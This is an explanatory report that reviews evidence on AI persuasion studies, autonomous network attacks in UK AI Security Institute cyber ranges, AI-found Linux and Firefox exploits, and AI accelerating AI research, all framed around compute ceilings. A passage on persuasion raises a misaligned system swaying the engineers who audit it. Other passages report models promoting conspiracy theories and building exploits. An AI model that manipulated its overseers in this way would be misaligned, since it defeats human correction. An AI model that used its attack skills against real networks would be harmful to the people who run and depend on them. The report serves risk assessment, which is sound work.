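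*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased support for the side it argued for by 19 percentage points, GPT-5 by 16 and Grok 4 by 12. Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models in that experiment, although Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with about ten times as much compute as GPT-5. The results also cast doubt on the table's row about instructing models to rely on information. That instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11, and it brought no gain overall.

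Persuasion therefore has no obvious D, because it rises gradually with compute and no experiment has found a level at which it suddenly becomes dangerous. If the standard is a short message as persuasive as a person's, D was already below 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024. If it is conversation as persuasive as that of a leading model from mid-2024, D was below 10²⁴ FLOP, at least with a larger model's help. Both amounts of compute are within even MIRI's ceiling.

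### Accuracy and conspiracy theories

The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and found that 81 percent were accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. This version's accuracy rate was also about 13 percentage points lower than that of its less persuasive predecessor.

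The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect. Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and those that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive.

A model's use of false claims may matter more when it is arguing for a false conclusion. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects was not statistically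 significant, so the truth had no clear advantage. Ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive as this version in both directions.

An instruction to use only accurate arguments reduced the increase in belief to 4.6 points and barely weakened the model's ability to argue against conspiracies. True facts can support most political positions, but fewer support a false conspiracy theory. This may be why requiring accuracy made the model so much less persuasive here, and why fabrication added so little in the British study. The truthful model could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. After the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level.

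In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction to promote the theory and lowered belief by 14 points. A developer can therefore train a capable model to resist this use, but such training does not protect against someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model to comply.

### Expert persuaders and lasting effects

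The best models now persuade better than human experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models against elite debaters, including four world champions, and against professional canvassers. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. In a separate test, people could give a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised 15 pence more per person than canvassers who had worked for a firm that once raised money for that charity.

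Much of the AI's advantage came from writing longer replies faster. The AI wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Small models can also write long replies quickly, so this advantage probably doesn't depend on a frontier-sized training run.

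Most of AI's persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports no decline in a chatbot's influence on moral judgments after two weeks, but only about 50 people took part.

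*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI could get people to sign petitions, but the approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behavior most. Emphasizing information was among the best approaches for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign petitions. The 1.59-point gain in opinion for each tenfold increase in compute may therefore not hold for behavior.

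### Whether persuasion is a catastrophic risk

A shift of a few points in a survey is far from mass manipulation. Participants are paid to pay attention, and many have no strong view on the issue. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that even in a presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points. A lasting shift of that size could decide a close election, which would be serious but in most cases not catastrophic.

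Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. They judged that chatbots were good at getting people to accept messages but that traditional campaigning was much easier to scale, so chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots. American campaigns have since begun to experiment with AI that exchanges text messages with voters (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, October 2026). But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence that the large effects in studies had carried over to the real world.

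People who worry about AI persuasion reply that a single conversation is the wrong test, because people talk to the same assistant every day, often about personal matters, and a company or government that controlled it could influence millions of them for years. Most experiments don't measure such long-term influence. According to *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of repeated persuasive conversations, studies often measure opinions only right after a single exposure.

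Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested part of this reply in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 people spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the quiet version shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

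The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. Although the researchers added features to steer people toward economic topics, 40 percent of those with the persuasive version never encountered the argument. Those who did changed their views only slightly, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them were no more persuaded than the rest. The quiet approach also led users to find the chatbot more biased and made them less willing to keep using it.

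This is good evidence that a company could not easily shift public opinion by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions. It does not settle whether personal, continuous contact at scale could do so, and the stronger forms of such contact remain untested. Velez and colleagues did not train their models to persuade, studied one issue, and told people in advance that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. People also form a much weaker bond with a new assistant over eight weeks than with a trusted companion over years.

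Persuading a few key people may be more dangerous than swaying mass opinion. Tadepalli describes an older worry that an AI unable to act directly could convince people to act for it, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention that a misaligned system might sway the people who audit it. Such a system would need to persuade only a few engineers or officials, who already read what it writes as part of their job. The best reason to doubt mass manipulation is the difficulty of reaching an audience, which would offer little protection in this case. But these people would be experts on guard against deception, and the experiments on political opinions give little idea of how well a model of any size would persuade them.

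## Tests of AI systems attacking computer networks

Researchers can test cyberattacks more completely than biological weapons or mass persuasion. A laboratory can build a test network, let a model attack it and check how far it got, without harming anyone. Many of the public results come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines leading models before and after release. In its latest test, reported on December 1, 2026, two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every run they finished, with no human help.

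The institute gives models individual security puzzles and uses the results to estimate the length of task each model can complete reliably. It also has models attack whole simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. The best models can solve nearly all the puzzles, so the ranges now provide most of the information about their abilities.

### Puzzles and the length of tasks

In a "capture the flag" challenge, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small test system to retrieve hidden text. The UK's AI Security Institute has used a suite of 95 security tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos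 Preview's cyber capabilities*.

A success rate doesn't show how much work a model can do by itself, so the institute also calculates a time horizon. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon doubles every d months, its length after t months is

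h(t) = h(0) × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, which is 5.9-fold growth a year. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's separate data on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

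Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours should take about 23 months at 4.7 months per doubling. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a little over six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5, and it solved all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. Part of that jump comes from comparing Mythos Preview with Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized line. Six tasks are also a small sample, and the institute had few human timings for them. The main problem is that the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the suite can no longer measure where the best models start to fail.

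The trend combines the effects of larger training runs and better methods, and a ceiling would stop only the growth in training runs. As a rough estimate, suppose that task length depends only on effective compute, which grew 10.7-fold a year by the measurements in Crox's rerun of Davidson's model. If training compute stopped growing while methods kept improving threefold a year, the doubling time would lengthen by a factor of ln 10.7 / ln 3, or about 2.2. Task length would then double every 10 months instead of every 4.7, so progress would slow considerably but continue.

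### Simulated company networks

A real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines, and a model that can solve each kind of puzzle might still fail to complete the whole attack. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a test range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

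| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
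| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference could be chance, but the later version also succeeded on Cooling Tower, which makes a real improvement more likely. The first version had failed in the part of Cooling Tower made up of ordinary office computers, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

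Both ranges were easy targets in important ways. The models started with access to the network, and the institute had deliberately left a weak route through The Last Ones. Nobody was defending the networks, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against good defenses.

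Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted attack route. The AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it, while OpenAI's July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

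The newer Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute observed both models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating.

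Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the institute's reservations about the result. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login credentials, so the test shows what a model can do after someone has already gained a foothold. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in.

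The models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, so they are reliable on this network, but the runs didn't test any others. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, covers more targets. Of its 226 challenges based on real systems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. GPT-6 Astra still failed 140, so its perfect record on Zero Energy doesn't extend to every target.

If the forum guess that Claude Mythos was trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP is right for the Preview version, that much compute was enough by spring 2026 for a model to complete a full attack on a weakly defended network. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to the Astra models' perfect record came from a larger training run rather than better methods. The institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

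OpenAI's safeguards were off during the Zero Energy test, so ordinary ChatGPT users would not get the same help. Safeguards offer much less protection on open-weight models, whose users can remove them. In summer 2026, the AI Security Institute measured how far such models trail the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on the puzzles and Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on the ranges. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on the 70 puzzles in this comparison.

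If the lag stays the same, a model with GPT-6 Astra's attack skills will become available to download between January and April 2027. A ceiling on training compute could delay that model if it took effect before then and the developer still needed a training run above the ceiling. It could not undo the release once people had downloaded the model.

### More computing power during an attack

Models do better on these tests when they can use more tokens, because they can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. The institute limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under the limit, and solved the sixth every time without it.

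On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, models could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many. The institute expects that results would keep improving beyond that. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that performance rises with the logarithm of inference compute, with no plateau in the range tested. In simplified form,

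steps completed = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

where a and b differ from model to model. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about b steps, so further progress is always available but each gain costs ten times as much as the one before.

D therefore depends on how much inference compute an attacker can afford. The institute also found that recent models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so an attacker cannot simply make up for a weak model by running it longer. A ceiling that kept new models weak would also reduce how much they gain from extra inference, but it would not limit inference with the Astra models or Mythos, which already exist.

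An attack takes very little computation compared with training. A model performs about two FLOP per token for each parameter it uses. If it uses a trillion parameters (an assumption, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the figure), 100 million tokens take

2 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That amount of computation is less than a millionth of the estimate for training Grok 4. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored could perform that smaller computation in about three and a half hours at full speed, though chips usually run well below full speed when they generate text.

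Unlike a cap on training runs, a frozen stock of chips would limit inference, because attackers would have to compete for chips with everyone else who uses AI. That would matter most for large operations, such as attacking thousands of networks at once or searching huge amounts of software for flaws. It would hardly affect a single attack, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would still cost only about $1,700 if scarcity made computing ten times as expensive.

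### GPT-6 Cyber's search for software flaws

Besides breaking into networks, models can search widely used software for unfixed flaws. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released a security-tuned version of GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set.

According to OpenAI's figures, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and developed working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had developed exploits for 166 under the same research setup. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classified as high severity, and showed that 30 known flaws were more serious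 than people had thought.

The Linux comparison probably exaggerates the difference between model generations, because GPT-5.6 Sol was a general model and GPT-6 Cyber had special training in security. OpenAI also compared GPT-6 Cyber with its direct predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about. The score rose from 32.1 to 48.5 percent, a substantial gain but much smaller than the almost sixfold increase on Linux.

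OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. The Firefox result has the most outside support, since Mozilla rated the flaws and released fixes. Each of the 948 Linux exploits lets someone who already has limited access to a computer take full control of it, so an attacker would still need another way to get in. The exploits would help once an attacker has that initial access, which is also where the institute's ranges begin.

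OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, and *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) gives about $1,280 per flaw. A government or a large criminal group could afford that today. If a chip shortage raised the price tenfold, to $12 million, most criminals might be unable to afford the search, but states still could. An attacker with less money could still pay for a smaller search, and one usable flaw may be enough.

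### Whether defenders gain as much

A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the people who maintain the software. OpenAI's Linux search produced both an exploit and a patch for each of the 948 flaws. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic worked with Mozilla and had Claude Opus 4.6 examine Firefox for two weeks. The model found 22 flaws, including 14 of high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Defenders also have an advantage of scale, since one fix protects everyone who installs it.

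Formal verification could help defenders even more. It uses a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, to show that a program cannot fail in a specified way, rather than looking for flaws one by one. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it had found. This work used to be too slow for most software; experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of one small operating system.

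If a proof rules out a whole class of flaws, a stronger model cannot find new flaws of that class later, however much inference compute it uses. Verification is therefore the best example of a lasting gain. But each proof covers only the properties someone chose to specify, sometimes only for inputs up to a set size. Proofs about 123 libraries also don't protect against stolen passwords or badly configured networks.

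The main reply is that defenders must also fix the flaws they find. Users are at risk from the day an attacker can exploit a flaw until the day they install a fix. AI lets attackers exploit flaws sooner, but getting fixes installed still depends largely on people. OpenAI acknowledged in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that discovery alone does not protect users and that many volunteer and professional maintainers must handle more reports in the same amount of time. The Hacker News (2026) adds that attackers use AI to exploit newly disclosed flaws sooner, and that capable models can struggle to fix a flaw completely or without adding a new one.

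Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks attackers have a more basic advantage, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). He argues that an attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds and can keep trying until it does. Defenders often have no such signal, and a mistake can shut down the systems they are trying to protect. A person therefore has to consider and take responsibility for each important change, so defenders cannot automate their work as freely as attackers can. This argument applies better to running a network than to fixing software, where maintainers can test a patch before releasing it.

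OpenAI's answer, which it defended in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), is to give trusted defenders its best models first, before attackers can use similar ones on a large scale. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind the newest closed models, so defenders have roughly that long to find and fix the flaws that the closed models can exploit. That may be enough time for Firefox, which updates itself on most computers, but it is much too little for hospital equipment or factory controls that owners update once a year or never.

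Software makers responded quickly in 2026. Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that the Linux project patched more than a thousand flaws in October and that officials had seen no matching rise in exploitation by early November. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, many of which basic security work would have removed. Defenders with the best tools may therefore keep up with attackers, while organizations that neglect basic security work fall further behind.

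A training ceiling might shift the balance toward defenders even if it came too late to prevent dangerous models. Each stronger model currently reveals new flaws for maintainers to fix. If GPT-6 Cyber's 948 exploits include all 166 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a Linux project that had fixed everything Sol could exploit would still have had 782 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber could exploit. If no stronger models arrived, maintainers could gradually fix most of the flaws that existing models can find at a reasonable cost. Better methods and larger inference budgets would still turn up new flaws, so defenders would have more time but would not finish. A chip freeze would also keep stronger models from arriving, but it would raise the price of defenders' own searches, and they have far more software to check than an attacker who needs only one way in.

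## Measurements of AI doing AI research

An AI system that improves training methods makes a compute ceiling less effective, because it lowers T as well as D. Systems that attack networks or sway voters can do damage below the ceiling, but they don't weaken it. If automated research goes far enough, a ceiling that once prevented transformative AI will no longer do so, even if every developer obeys it.

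Suppose T starts at 1,000 times the ceiling. If methods become g times as efficient each year, T falls to the ceiling after ln 1,000 / ln g years. With a threefold yearly gain, this takes 6.3 years. If AI doubles the pace of research, each year brings two years' worth of progress, so the yearly gain becomes ninefold and the time halves to 3.1 years. If research starts at the pace that gives a threefold yearly gain, and that pace doubles every year because each generation of models does more of the research, T reaches the ceiling in 2.4 years.

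A much lower ceiling helps surprisingly little against the last kind of growth. Cotra's medium-horizon estimate for 2026 is about 40 million times MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. With that gap, the three answers are 15.9, 8.0 and 3.6 years.

All these figures assume that a ceiling would not slow the research itself. Whether that is true depends on how much AI contributes to research today and how much compute the research requires.

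### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the most thorough outside study of a company's research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

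The public part of the evidence is an index that Anthropic modeled on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

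METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising over the next year. But people still direct the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

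Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions include METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of possible bottlenecks, which someone setting a compute ceiling would most want to know. METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company.

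### Other explanations for the speed-up

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A third explanation is that Anthropic's pace doubled because of an improvement in training, and that AI had little to do with it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts on LessWrong, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace, but a year earlier. That change came in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents with it because they were not yet good enough. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 may have come from the same improvement, made later.

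METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It attributes the continued fast pace mostly to AI, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore fairly well supported, but readers must largely trust METR about its cause. The cause matters for a ceiling because AI that does research can keep lowering T, whereas a one-time improvement in training lowers it only once.

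Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made the researchers more productive but thinks METR gave it too much of the credit. Researchers who produce more ideas need more compute to test them, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its compute for research and development in step. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

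software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labor and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain, measured in logarithms. Applying that split to METR's 80 percent attributes about 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and another 36 percent to R&D compute. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, and concludes that the case for restricting R&D compute is stronger than it appears from METR's figure. METR's finding about training compute is consistent with his conclusion, because experiments use compute too.

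### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, whose current version took effect on July 8, 2026, sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that reaching the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

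For most of the year, Anthropic held that AI had not gone that far. In February it argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, because the company had relied on a small staff survey, counted one missing answer as a negative one, and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it automated all of it.

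Anthropic said in its public report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup factor just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

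Anthropic's position on whether it had met the threshold changed within days in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic first told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, stated that the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, Anthropic told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

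Zinner notes that both November statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. The second is a forecast, so it provides little evidence about how much compute a model needs to speed up research this much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks the observed acceleration had already crossed the threshold. OpenAI, which uses a different standard, has rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement.

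### A test of research judgment

Company-wide figures mix the effects of AI, staff, compute and new methods. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) isolated research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight problems typical of AI development, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test decided what to try and interpreted the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip.

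Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many from leading AI companies, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding model. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. The main score is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

for the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The multiplier of the best models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has since doubled about every three.

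This result is directly relevant to a ceiling on computing power, because it measures how far better thinking can replace more computing. For these problems, giving the work to Opus 5.5 was like giving the human expert a chip 2.3 times as fast. The experiments also used very little computing power. Forty hours on an H100 is at most about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a seventieth of the threshold for monitoring training runs in MIRI's draft treaty.

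The models match an expert's result sooner and sooner, but their ability to surpass it has improved much more slowly. The quality of their final results, regardless of how quickly they reached them, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. They are also worse than experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any smaller gain, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

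The problems were also convenient because a model could score its work quickly and with little noise, which is often impossible in real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for an original component, meaning one that did not exist anywhere in the literature. They found none, but the human experts' submissions contained none either, so the problems may not have required invention.

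When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the probability that improving taste alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that taste improves as fast for experiments on thousands of chips as for those on one.

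### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Economists would describe the underlying question with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. Research needs thinking labor (L), from people or AI, and compute for experiments (K). A standard form for the combined research effort is

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of thinking, and thinking beyond that amount adds nothing. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the form Greenblatt used. If σ is above 1, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments.

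The table shows what happens when K is frozen and labor grows. Compute and labor have equal weight, and research effort starts at 1.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labor | Effort with 100 times the labor | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cotra used the case where σ is 1 to work out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Effective compute grows at a rate of k + s, where k is the logarithmic growth rate of training compute and s is that of the methods' efficiency. To double this rate while k stays the same, methods must improve 2 + k/s times as fast as before. Cotra puts this multiple at about 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up. If compute for experiments is unchanged, labor must then rise by the square of the multiple,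 or 4- to 9-fold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that the increase in labor is now about 10-fold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain. METR has found that self-reports like these are unreliable, so the agreement may be a coincidence. If it isn't, a very large increase in labor has sped up discovery by perhaps a factor of three, which would mean that experiments already limit research considerably without stopping it.

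Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether research could feed on itself with all hardware frozen. In their model, the efficiency of algorithms, A, improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

θ is a constant, λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and φ describes whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. Once AI can replace human researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, so L grows along with A.

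If σ is above 1, progress becomes explosive when φ + λ > 1, which is possible according to earlier research. If σ is below 1, the frozen experiments limit F, and progress becomes explosive only when φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then have been enough to start an explosion. Without an explosion, A still rises, but at a slowing percentage rate, so T would keep falling under a freeze.

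Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, the two inputs must be good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ was 2.58.

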